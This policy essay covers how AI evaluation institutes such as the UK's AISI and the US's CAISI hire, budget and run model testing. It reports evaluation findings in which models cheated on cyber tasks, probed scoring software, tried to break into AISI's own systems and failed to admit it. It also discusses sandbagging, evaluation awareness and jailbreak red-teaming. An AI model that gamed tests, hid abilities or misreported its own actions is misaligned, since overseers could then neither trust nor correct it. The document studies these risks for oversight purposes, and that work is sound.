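AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic's announcement. It probably had the model for longer than that, since its *Expression of Interest*, a notice for people who might join its cyber team, gives Mythos Preview as an example of pre-deployment testing. Even so, most of the work was done before the model arrived.

A new institute with equally good researchers and the same access would not have been able to publish in six days. AISI's team was already building ranges fourteen months earlier, in February 2025. By late March 2026 it had published results for seven models on two ranges, which it could compare with Mythos Preview's. It also had Inspect, the evaluation software it had released publicly in 2024, so it didn't need to write new code to run and record the tests. A study with the security company Irregular had already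 shown that tests with small token budgets underestimate what recent models can do in cyber tasks. AISI also already worked with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and could point readers to its guidance.

Preparation of this kind also goes out of date. AISI's next range was "Zero Energy", the simulated network that two OpenAI models took over in every completed run. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, so the range can still distinguish older models from newer ones, but it can't show which of two strong models is better, or how much better the next one will be. A founder who hires range designers for a single project will need them again within months, so it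 makes more sense to give at least some of them permanent posts.

### Tests that need other specialists

A cyber range can show whether an attack worked, because the attack takes place inside it. Chemical and biological testing has no equivalent, since the institute will not make a pathogen to check whether a model's instructions are right. A scientist who has worked in a laboratory has to judge the instructions and recognise steps that would fail there. AISI's *Expression of Interest* for its Chem Bio team lists work on "realistic pathways to harm", which depends on knowing what would stop an amateur.

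DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release, describes AI systems outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them. Testing scientific knowledge requires experts to write the questions and set the standard. Testing whether AI helps non-experts in the laboratory takes far longer to arrange, because it requires a laboratory, novices and a qualified supervisor.

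Some of the work also needs people who understand both biology and machine learning. In October 2026 AISI published a test of whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited information. If agents can do this, restricting access to the original tools offers less protection.

In safeguard red-teaming, the scarce skill is attacking AI systems. In its *Misuse Red Team* advert, AISI looked for hands-on research experience with language models, publications at leading machine-learning conferences, and the ability to write clean research code. The successful applicant might design automated attacks on a model's safeguards or study how someone could corrupt its training data. This specialist doesn't have to know how to make anthrax, but the team needs access to a biologist who can tell whether a recipe extracted from the model would work.

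Red teams often report the strength of a safeguard as the time they needed to break it. According to DSIT, the time AISI's red team took to find a universal jailbreak (a general way round a model's safety rules) rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. This measure depends on the red team's skill, so an institute with a weaker team would take longer to break the same safeguards and would wrongly report that they were stronger.

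A study of persuasion measures people, so it needs a social scientist. To find out whether a chatbot changes political opinions, researchers have to recruit participants, measure their views before and after the conversation, and compare them with people who had a different conversation or none. AISI's Human Influence team ran experiments of this type that were published in *Science*. A machine-learning researcher could set up the chatbot quickly, but might not notice if a badly worded survey question produced the effect. Such a study would also be hard to fit into a few days of early access, so an institute will usually study persuasion using models that are already public.

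### What the job descriptions say

AISI divides these tasks between two fairly distinct roles in its job adverts. It usually expects research scientists to have publications, and it makes research engineers responsible for keeping the systems reliable, fast and reproducible. In the Mythos test, a scientist's job was to decide on ten attempts and a budget of 100 million tokens, and an engineer's was to make sure all ten ran under the same conditions. AISI lets people combine the two roles or alternate between them, which is sensible because scientists who have never built an evaluation tend to ask for ones that can't be built.

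The domain expert knows the field in which the model might do harm. AISI's *Cyber Security researcher* describes someone who designs challenges, advises machine-learning scientists on how to interpret the results, and helps write the reports. Applicants might have tested companies' defences for a living or earned rewards for finding software flaws. The advert does not require experience in machine learning, so the institute can recruit from a much larger group than the one AI companies are competing for.

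Infrastructure engineers look after the machines and software that everyone else depends on. Built In London's *AI Security Institute*, a page of job summaries, includes a post for someone to add features to Inspect and host open models on the institute's own computers. When the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute, a list of its vacancies from Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, already included a chief information security officer.

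Delivery staff keep projects moving. Built In London lists a post whose holder turns vague technical questions about chemistry and biology into manageable projects, removes obstacles and deals with other departments. Policy staff connect the research to decisions ministers must make. The workstream lead, who runs a research team, does both kinds of work. According to AISI's *Workstream Lead*, this person must make sure the research answers questions policymakers and operational staff actually have, and be able to explain technical work to people without technical training.

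The American centre, CAISI, has combined several of these roles in one job. It advertised for a "Member of Technical Staff" on its Frontier Assessment team to develop evaluations, build the software for them, analyse trends in AI and brief officials. Hiring generalists gives a small centre flexibility, and someone who has run a test can answer officials' questions about it directly. But few people are excellent at all four tasks, and a generalist is likely to neglect whichever has no immediate deadline.

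### How AISI and CAISSI divide the work

CAISSI has six teams. The table lists each one next to the part of AISI that does the most similar work, though the match is approximate.

| CAISSI team | Main work | Closest part of AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Security | Attacks on AI agents, including hijacking and data poisoning; guidance on secure development | Red Team |
| Applied Systems | Studies of AI in real use; checks on whether benchmarks measure what they should | Human Influence, with some work elsewhere |
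| Chem/Bio | Tests of chemical and biological capabilities, including the design of biological molecules | Chem Bio |
| Cyber | Tests of how well models find and exploit software flaws | Cyber and Autonomous Systems |
| Frontier Assessment | General capabilities of American and foreign systems; software for rapid testing; briefings | Spread across several teams |
| Partnerships | Agreements with companies and universities; guidelines and voluntary standards | Policy and delivery staff |

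AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team covers hacking, a model's ability to act independently, and its ability to do AI research. These fit together because evaluators can test them with many of the same long computer tasks. CAISI keeps cyber separate and gives general capabilities to Frontier Assessment, which also studies how foreign systems compare with American ones. This comparison suits the centre's mandate on international competition and requires analysts who can follow the Chinese AI industry and run tests.

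AISI puts more effort than CAISSI into studying whether a model might work against its own users. It has tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research and how well companies' monitoring systems would catch an agent that tried. None of CAISSI's teams focuses mainly on this subject, although Agent Security studies reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

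The overlap is large enough for the two institutes to share work. In 2026 they jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, an open model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. A founder in a smaller country could cover a missing specialism by working with another institute, at least for models that anyone can download. At the end of September 2026, NIST listed none of CAISI's six teams as hiring.

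### How a missing skill shows in the results

Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and, on the five outside cyber security, allowed between ten and a thousand times the usual number of tokens. Scores rose substantially on several of them, including tests of advanced mathematics and computer work. Newer models usually scored higher at large token budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. An institute that keeps using the same small budget may therefore most underestimate the newest models, which are the ones ministers are asking about. Evaluators could not spot the mistake from the final score, because a capable model that runs out of tokens and an incapable model can both score zero.

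A poorly designed task can measure something other than what its designers intended, even when the team is experienced. AISI built "Zero Energy" with help from SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design. Help Net Security reported that an error in the router's settings let the models fake connections from inside the network and reach protected services straight away. AISI had meant them to break through the outer machines first. The test therefore showed what the models could do from inside a company's network, but not whether they could get in.

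A technical choice from the previous year also limited what the result showed. AISI runs its virtual machines inside other virtual machines, and some Windows security features worked badly there, so the engineers turned them off. One was Credential Guard, which protects login details, and the models' goal was to recover an administrator's password in scrambled form. AISI published these problems itself, and Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will test starting points both inside and outside the network. An institute without a cyber specialist to check the set-up might have announced that AI could break into a well-defended company from the outside.

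The choice of specialists can distort an evaluation's results. RAND's researchers point out that testing only attacks leaves out any help AI gives defenders, so a team made up only of attackers may overstate the danger a new model adds. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government case study, warns that evaluation in artificial environments gives only a limited understanding of real-world use. Including a few staff who have defended a working network would help with both problems.

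The effects of a badly written report are harder to document, because there is little to record when nobody acts on it. The NCSC's response to "Zero Energy" shows what a useful report can lead to. Few managers would know what to do if told that a model had recovered the password hash of a domain's built-in administrator account. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, told organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix known software flaws within hours instead of days. He also made clear that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Writing advice like that requires someone who understands both the experiment and the readers, and an institute that hires only researchers may not have anyone who does.

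## Staffing research that improves evaluation methods

An institute with all the staff it needs for a test like the one on Mythos Preview could still give ministers less reliable answers each year, because models change while the tests stay the same. Tasks become too easy, and models may detect that they are being tested. Agents find ways to score well without doing the task. A token limit that was ample last year cuts off the best models before they finish. Keeping evaluation methods up to date is research in its own right, and it requires some people an institute would not think to hire if it planned only for the next release.

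### Tests that get too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the top that it can't show which of them is better. A comparison with human experts can stop being useful before then. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 as its first public account of two years of testing, includes results from two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models overtook the biology experts at the start of 2024, and by 2025 the best scored about 60% higher than the experts, or roughly 61% of the marks, so the biology test was still far from saturated. But once a model knows more than the expert a criminal might have consulted, a slightly higher score on a knowledge test gives officials little information about what extra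 harm is possible.

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, writes that measuring models against people helps evaluators predict how a model will do on entirely new tasks, but that many benchmarks built on this comparison stop being useful as models get very good.

AISI added tests that are harder to run. It asked models to write laboratory protocols, scored them out of 10 for feasibility, and tried some of them in a laboratory to check the scores. It also compared two groups of non-experts who wrote protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for the group using frontier models as for the group using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

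An institute running studies like that benefits from a measurement specialist as well as a biologist and a social scientist. According to NIST, CAISI's Applied Systems team checks benchmarks for "construct, predictive, and statistical validity". A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it claims to measure. Researchers in educational and psychological testing have worked on this problem for decades, and few AI companies compete to hire them.

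NIST started a programme in July 2026 that keeps its test data from developers so that models can't learn the questions in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Even secret questions become too easy as models improve, so the programme invites outside researchers and domain experts to supply new ones.

### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its results may be a poor guide to how it behaves with customers.

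Test environments can reveal more than their builders expect. AISI reported that the open-source agent that worked out its name from inside a sealed environment in April 2026 also reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite the engineers' initial countermeasures. The environment therefore contained usable clues, but this doesn't show that models in ordinary evaluations look for such clues or act on them.

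The most worrying possibility is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. By late 2025 AISI had found that models could sometimes do this when told to, but had no evidence of a model trying it unprompted. It is hard to be confident in the second finding because a model that fails on purpose gets the same score as one that can't do the task. In December 2025 AISI published an auditing game, which it used to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging. In an auditing game, one team prepares models that hide something and another tries to catch them.

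People who do this work need to study a model's internal activity, using interpretability tools, as well as its answers. AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a 2026 advert for its Model Transparency team, lists experiments with these tools to find misalignment "that isn't visible through behavioural evaluation alone". Cyber specialists and biologists don't normally have this skill, so a founder who wants to know whether a model is hiding an ability has to hire for it separately.

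### Agents that cheat

AISI defines cheating as breaking a task's rules, or going outside its scope, to reach the goal by a shortcut. The term does not imply that the model intends to deceive. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), AISI researchers built a monitor from a language model to read the full record of each cyber run and mark attempts to cheat. Every model tested had tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, and probed the scoring software for the answer. AISI treats these rates as minimums because the monitor misses some cases.

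In one case, the engineers had set up a task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

Asking models what they had done was a poor way to detect cheating. They did not consistently admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning traces often contained no mention of it either, and in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter more than ability. Evaluators therefore can't use a new model's capability to predict how often it will cheat.

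An institute needs engineers to build such a monitor, domain experts to label examples by hand, and someone who can estimate from those examples how much the monitor misses. AISI's staff still read transcripts before publishing any capability result, and the institute warns that the extra checking slows its work. Cheating can invalidate a result, and AISI says it significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

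### Scores that depend on the budget

Elicitation produced the largest correction to AISI's own numbers. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *More compute, more capability*, also from July 2026, AISI's Science of Evaluation team estimated the best models' time horizon at 80% reliability on its narrow cyber tasks. The estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million.

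The larger budget also changed the estimated speed of progress. AISI had earlier calculated, using the smaller budget, that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. Plans based on the original figure therefore depended partly on the budget set in AISI's software.

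Longer tasks use more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's rough guide is thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week or more.

More tokens don't help on every benchmark, though. In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues tested three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI on five benchmarks. Each model had five attempts per task and was sometimes told whether its answers were right. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 percentage points on average, but this average comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark that evaluators already run with large token budgets, going from 16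 million to 30 million added 0.3 points. Scores on HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, barely changed.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many subjects, letting models resubmit answers raised scores by 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right and by 9 points when they didn't. Evaluators have to decide which condition is closer to real misuse. A hacker finds out at once whether an attack has worked, while an amateur following a recipe for a toxin may not find out until much later, if at all.

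These questions need a research scientist who knows experimental design. AISI also has a Capabilities Post-Training team. According to AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, the team's task is to make sure the systems it evaluates perform at the limit of current technology. Post-training is further training of an already trained model, so the team needs people who have both trained and tested models.

### What ten runs can show

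Uncertainty is the easiest of these problems to quantify. The older version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 runs and the newer version in 6 of 10, which makes the newer version appear twice as good.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. If evaluators repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For small numbers of runs, statisticians often use the Wilson interval:

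(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 3 successes in 10 runs, p is 0.3 and the formula becomes (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, which gives 11% to 60%. With 6 successes in 10 runs, the formula becomes (0.792 ± 0.359) ÷ 1.384, which gives 31% to 83%.

The intervals overlap from 31% to 60%, so both versions could have the same true success rate, though the overlap doesn't prove that they do. Fisher's exact test compares the versions directly. If they were equally good, their nine successes would be split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time by chance. The newer version may well be better, but these runs are weak evidence for it. Even a model that fails all ten runs could have a true success rate of up to 28%.

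The obvious remedy is more runs. The table shows what the intervals would be if the success rates stayed at 30% and 60%. It also shows the most tokens each version could use at AISI's limit of 100 million per run.

| Runs of each version | Interval at 30% success | Interval at 60% success | Maximum tokens per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11–60% | 31–83% | 1 billion |
| 50 | 19–44% | 46–72% | 5 billion |
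| 100 | 22–40% | 50–69% | 10 billion |

Fifty runs would distinguish the two versions, at five times the cost. Beyond that, each extra run adds less precision, since halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many runs. All the runs would also use the same simulated network, so they wouldn't show whether the newer version is better at attacking a different one.

Partial-progress scores, such as AISI's count of completed steps, provide more information from each run. However, ten runs of a 32-step task don't provide 320 independent results, because a model stuck at step 12 usually can't attempt the later steps that depend on it. A small improvement in average steps may also matter less to a defender than whether the attacker ever gets complete control. The listed jobs of CAISSI's Frontier Assessment team include designing such measures for difficult agent tasks.

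Better statistical models help most when an institute has many tasks, and they can't make up for too little data, such as only ten runs. Runs come in groups because evaluators give a model the same task several times, and evaluators learn less about the model's general ability from five runs of one task than from one run each of five tasks. A hierarchical model accounts for this grouping. It estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, and uses results on one task to inform the estimates for others.

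AISI has also worked on reducing unnecessary runs. Its *Optimal stopping* (2026) introduces optstop, a tool that tracks uncertainty during an evaluation and stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise or has stopped changing. In nine set-ups using public benchmarks, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. If a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, optstop requires more data before stopping, because a single rare success may be what the evaluators are looking for. AISI acknowledges that an institute with capacity for only ten runs will save much less. With larger suites, evaluators could use the saved runs for more attempts at the hardest tasks.

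### What AISI and NIST have published

AISI's most widely useful product is probably Inspect, an evaluation framework with ready-made parts for writing prompts, connecting models to tools, running multi-turn conversations and grading answers with a second model. In November 2024 AISI added dozens of ready-to-run evaluations, and in August 2025 it added a toolkit for keeping agents inside a secure environment. *Early Stopping*, part of the Inspect documentation, explains how evaluators can add their own rules for skipping unnecessary runs. A new institute can use these tools instead of spending its first year writing its own.

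In 2025, AISI released HiBayES, a statistical framework for analysing evaluation results with hierarchical models. It then released a method for checking how reliable language models are as graders, and a protocol for elicitation experiments. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an early AISI case study, examined 6,390 test transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long, and found refusals and faults in how models used their tools. Counting the affected runs as ordinary failures would have understated the models' capabilities.

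AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute had shared its findings mainly within government and with AI companies before the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. For most of the results in the report, AISI repeated each task ten times. It found, for example, that success on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

Outsiders can't repeat most of these tests because AISI keeps the details of the dangerous ones secret. AISI also chose not to compare named models or developers. It acknowledged that it might be underestimating what models can do at their best, and the later work on token budgets suggests this caution was justified. In the report, AISI estimated that the doubling time for cyber tasks was at most roughly eight months.

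NIST has concentrated on guidance for other evaluators. It released the draft of AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations, for public comment until 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's three stages: setting the objective and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. All the draft's practices are voluntary.

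In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, the document on statistics), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend generalised linear mixed models, the family that includes the hierarchical models described above. They show how to separate the sources of variation in a score and estimate the difficulty of each question. According to Future Ethics' *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, they tried the approach on 22 AI models and three well-known benchmarks. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* lists hidden assumptions and a failure to say how uncertain a result is among the faults NIST wanted to correct.

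AI 800-4 deals with monitoring after release. NIST used workshops with practitioners and a review of published research to identify current practices and unsolved problems. The document is the least like a test manual, but it addresses what happens once the public has the model, which no pre-release test can measure.

NIST's testers have also developed their own methods. A March 2026 presentation describes a system that attacks AI agents automatically, keeps the attacks that work best and varies them to produce stronger ones (NIST, 2026). The centre found that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist an attacker who adapts. These benchmarks underestimate attackers in the same way that tests with too few tokens underestimate models.

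### Making time for research

Testing a model that arrives two weeks before its release is more urgent than studying confidence intervals, so staff will keep postponing the study unless managers decide otherwise.

AISI's research agenda separates general research on measurement from work on particular risks, and assigns the measurement research to a separate team, Science of Evaluations and Capabilities Post-Training. The team's output is good evidence for this arrangement, and it has changed how the institute tests models. AISI says it now evaluates models at several budgets and is working out the smallest budget that gives an informative result. The team doesn't need to be large to be useful. *Knowing When to Stop*, the optstop paper, lists Pilditch as its only author.

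If methods researchers work in a separate team, testers may run evaluations without consulting them. McFadyen and colleagues reused results from two AISI cyber evaluations, but had to leave them out of several analyses because the testers had not collected them under the main experiment's conditions. A methods researcher at the planning meeting might have prevented this with little extra work.

CAISI spreads the work of improving evaluation methods across its teams, and even the cyber team and the chemistry and biology team must improve their own methods. The centre can also draw on the rest of NIST, which specialises in measurement. According to NIST's *New Report*, its Information Technology Laboratory jointly produced AI 800-3. An institute inside an ordinary ministry would find this model harder to copy because it has no such laboratory nearby.

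Protected time means testers keep a fixed part of the week or year for research. The best argument for it is that testers see problems first. AISI's Red Team, for example, published the cheating study. But neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published how much time its testers get for research, so there is no good evidence on whether they keep that time during a busy month of releases. AISI warns that pressure to move fast may make it difficult for outside evaluators even to verify their results properly.

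Rotation moves people between testing and methods research for several months at a time. It should keep the research practical and spread new techniques, but it interrupts long projects. The evidence for rotation is indirect. AISI probes models with mixed teams of cyber and AI specialists, and says this shows better what a sophisticated attacker could do than automated tests alone. That supports mixing skills, and rotation is one way to do it.

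An institute with a dozen researchers would probably do best to make evaluation methods the main job of one or two people. They would help plan each evaluation and read its results, but otherwise stay off the testing rota. A separate team makes more sense for an organisation the size of the AI Security Institute, which has over 100 technical staff.

### Could universities do it instead?

Much of this research can be done outside government. McFadyen and colleagues ran their main experiment on public benchmarks and released models, AISI also tested optstop on public benchmarks, and NIST's statistical work used tests that any university can download. Universities employ more statisticians than any evaluation institute, and Princeton's researchers sent NIST findings on the reliability of AI agents although NIST did not employ them. A government may therefore be hiring a methods team for work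 it could have funded through a research grant.

The usual argument for doing this research in government is that universities lack access to unreleased models, and for some of the research that argument is strong. AISI and CAISI can test such models with safeguards switched off. NIST's agreements with developers also waive the terms of service so that its staff can attack a model's safeguards, while a university researcher who did the same to a commercial product might lose their account. AISI also advertises "unique access to reasoning traces from multiple labs", but it did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 for the cheating study.

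Companies could also give universities access, and universities and government institutes already share staff. Two of the five people who wrote the token-budget paper hold university affiliations as well as posts at AISI, one at Oxford and one at Harvard. Access therefore justifies in-house research on cheating, evaluation awareness and elicitation, where it matters to have the newest models and to be able to remove safeguards. It is a much weaker reason for an in-house programme of general statistics. For that, a founder could rely mostly on universities and hire one good statistician who can tell which of their methods suit ten expensive runs on a single network.

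## Deciding the size, the budget and what to buy in

An institute can hire one good statistician and leave the rest of the statistics to universities, which costs much less than employing a whole team. It faces the same choice for range design, laboratory work and most of the other skills an evaluation needs, and its budget limits how much of the work its own staff can do. Published budget figures are easy to misread because some cover a single year and others four years, and some have been approved by legislators while others have only been requested by officials.

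### The British budget

The British government awarded AISI £240 million in its Spending Review of June 2025, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. That October, DSIT (2025) divided it into £60 million for each of the four financial years from 2026/27 to 2029/30, down from £66 million in 2025/26. The £66 million figure therefore overstates AISI's normal annual budget.

AISI's final budget for 2025/26 was about £69 million, slightly more than planned. The budget then fell 13% to £60 million, according to figures DSIT (2026) gave Parliament in May. DSIT intended the new budget to maintain current operations. It stays at £60 million in cash terms for four years, so inflation of 2% a year would reduce its purchasing power by about 6% by 2029/30. AISI had over 100 technical staff by July 2026, according to DSIT's (2026) annual accounts.

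All these figures are for research and development, and DSIT treats them as a guide rather than a firm commitment. DSIT's separate administration budget probably covers some of AISI's running costs, such as its share of the department's offices and personnel services. An institute outside a department would have to pay for those itself. DSIT also plans to move money away from programmes that underspend. An institute that budgets for 30 new researchers and finds only 15 could lose the unspent money, which gives its managers a reason to buy in work even when that isn't the best way to get it done.

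In the Budget of October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million for AISI's testing and research and for developing technical standards. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give the number of years the money covers, although it specifies three years for a smaller award to the AI Economics Institute. If AISI's money also covers three years, from 2027/28 to 2029/30, it will add £40 million a year and bring AISI's budget to £100 million a year. Over five years, it would add £24 million a year. A plan to hire permanent staff with this money would have to start from the yearly figure.

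The same Budget paid for several other new bodies. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, and £165 million for a biosecurity initiative that includes a new laboratory. AISI may be able to share work with them, but it will also compete with them for cyber specialists and biologists.

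### The American budget

Published figures for the American centre's annual budget include $10 million, $11 million and $15 million, and all are defensible. For fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement, including $10 million for the centre, according to a letter to Congress from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 25 other organisations.

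The $15 million figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. It includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to government technology. The loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, so the centre could spend about $5 million of it in each. The loan was for a narrower purpose, mainly helping federal agencies adopt AI securely, and it covered nothing after September 2026. A manager could sensibly use such a loan to buy computing time, but not to fund a permanent post.

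The $11 million is the starting point for the president's 2027 budget request. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, shows the centre's budget growing from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. IFP gives the request as $27 million, the $11 million base plus a $16 million expansion. Neither source explains the difference, or why the base is higher than the $10 million Congress approved. The $28 million figure is probably the better one, because Gates directs NIST's budget office. The difference is small in any case, since $1 million would pay for only two or three people.

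The request would also cut NIST's laboratory programmes by 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. In June 2026 the House of Representatives' version cut them slightly more. The centre draws on those laboratories for statistics and measurement, so it could lose some of the people who help it even if it gains $17 million.

IFP estimates that the centre would need $26 million a year to run basic evaluations and $84 million to do everything assigned to it in President Trump's AI Action Plan. The larger figure is close to AISI's budget of £60 million, which is about $80 million at $1.33 to the pound. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it spent the same share of its government budget on testing as Britain does. That looks too high. British public spending is roughly £1.3 trillion a year and American federal spending is about $7 trillion, so a British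 budget of £66 million would be equivalent to about $350 million in the United States.

Australia's government has allotted its institute A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year.

| Institute | Amount | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | about £69m | 2025/26 | Final budget; the plan was £66m |
| AISI | £60m a year | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Awarded; £240m in total |
| AISI | £120m in total | Years not stated | Added in October 2026 |
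| US centre | $10m | Fiscal year 2026 | Approved by Congress |
| US centre | about $15m | Fiscal year 2026 | The $10m plus half of a two-year loan |
| US centre | $28m | Fiscal year 2027 | Requested by the president |
| US centre | $84m a year | None set | Proposed by IFP |
| Australia's institute | A$29.9m in total | Four years | Allotted |

### What a hundred technical staff cost

Suppose an institute employs 100 technical staff at an average pay of £105,000, which is within AISI's range. If £62,000 of each person's pay is pensionable and the rest is an allowance, and the employer contributes about 29% of pensionable pay, as in the British civil service, pay and pensions together cost £12.3 million a year. This is under a fifth of the £66 million AISI planned for 2025/26 and just over a fifth of £60 million.

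The example leaves out National Insurance, a payroll tax that costs employers 15% of earnings above £5,000. It also leaves out support staff. IFP assumes one support post for every six to ten technical posts, which it says is in line with AISI and METR. At that ratio, 100 researchers and engineers would need up to 17 support staff. The table uses an assumed cost of £80,000 for each, including tax and pension.

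| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Technical pay | 100 × £105,000 | £10.5m |
| Employer pension | 100 × 29% of £62,000 | £1.8m |
| National Insurance | 100 × 15% of £100,000 | £1.5m |
| Support staff | 17 × £80,000 | £1.4m |
| Total | | £15.2m |
| Left from £60m | | £44.8m |

AISI also employs policy and delivery staff, so its real pay bill is higher. But even twice this figure would leave about half of the £60 million for other things.

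IFP divides its budget for the American centre very differently. It sets contracts and grants at 10% of the cost of staff and overheads, and computing at 8%. Out of $84 million, that is about $71 million for staff and overheads, $7 million for contracts and grants, and just under $6 million for computing.

Part of the contrast arises because IFP budgets about $350,000 for each employee, 1.8 times the salary, to cover NIST's other costs, such as benefits, buildings and equipment. Multiplying AISI's technical pay by 1.8 gives £18.9 million, still less than a third of £60 million. The rest of the contrast probably arises because AISI relies more on outside researchers and spends more on its experiments.

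### What the rest of the money buys

DSIT's research budget tables list AISI as a single line and don't separate pay, computing, contracts, grants and operations. AISI's published work at least shows what it has to pay for.

The cost of computing depends heavily on how long the tasks are. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, ten runs of "The Last Ones", with up to 100 million tokens each, would cost at most $5,000. But by AISI's rough guide, a task that takes a person a week or more needs billions of tokens. A single attempt with one billion would cost $5,000, and ten attempts at each of 100 such tasks would cost $5 million for one model. That is nearly all IFP would give the American centre for a year's computing, so its 8% share looks too low for an institute that wants to test long tasks.

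An institute doesn't always pay full price for models and computing. A developer may let testers use an unreleased model free of charge, and engineers can run open models on public machines. In 2023 the government promised AISI priority access to Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that opened in July 2025. DSIT pays to expand Britain's public AI computing from a different part of its budget, so the £60 million may not include some of AISI's computing. A country without such a supercomputer would have to budget for one or rent the capacity.

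Contracts pay for work such as building cyber ranges. Studies of human participants or laboratory protocols add costs for fees, materials and supervision. Operating costs include secure networks, the staff who protect them, and travel to meetings with other institutes.

Grants pay for research that AISI's staff don't have time to do. In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside research on keeping AI systems reliable and under human control. AISI provided only part of the money. Other governments, charities and companies, including the AI developer Anthropic, contributed the rest.

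### How many subjects a budget can cover

On IFP's assumptions, each employee requires about $450,000 of budget, including computing, contracts and overheads. A centre with $10 million could therefore employ about 22 people, one with $28 million about 62, and one with $84 million about 185. These are estimates, and the American centre's real headcount may differ.

If the centre's six teams shared 22 people equally, each would have fewer than four, even with no managers. With 62 people, each would have about ten. Four cyber specialists could test each new model on an existing range, but they would struggle to build the next range at the same time, since "Zero Energy" took AISI five months with outside help. A founder with a small budget would do better to cover two subjects properly than to give six teams three or four people each.

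IFP allots nearly twice as much to developing evaluations and standards ($24.6 million) as to running evaluations and monitoring the field ($13.7 million). It expects the institute to build most of its tests early, use them for many years, and then move the engineers to other work. Building tests early is sensible, because an institute needs them before the models arrive. But AISI has had to keep building harder tests as models improve, which suggests that the early tests won't last as long as IFP expects and that engineers will still be needed to build new ones.

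IFP suggests that the Commerce Department could use its Nonrecurring Expenses Fund, which typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year for one-time investments. The fund could pay for servers or a specialist laboratory, but staff salaries need a budget that Congress renews.

### What to hire for

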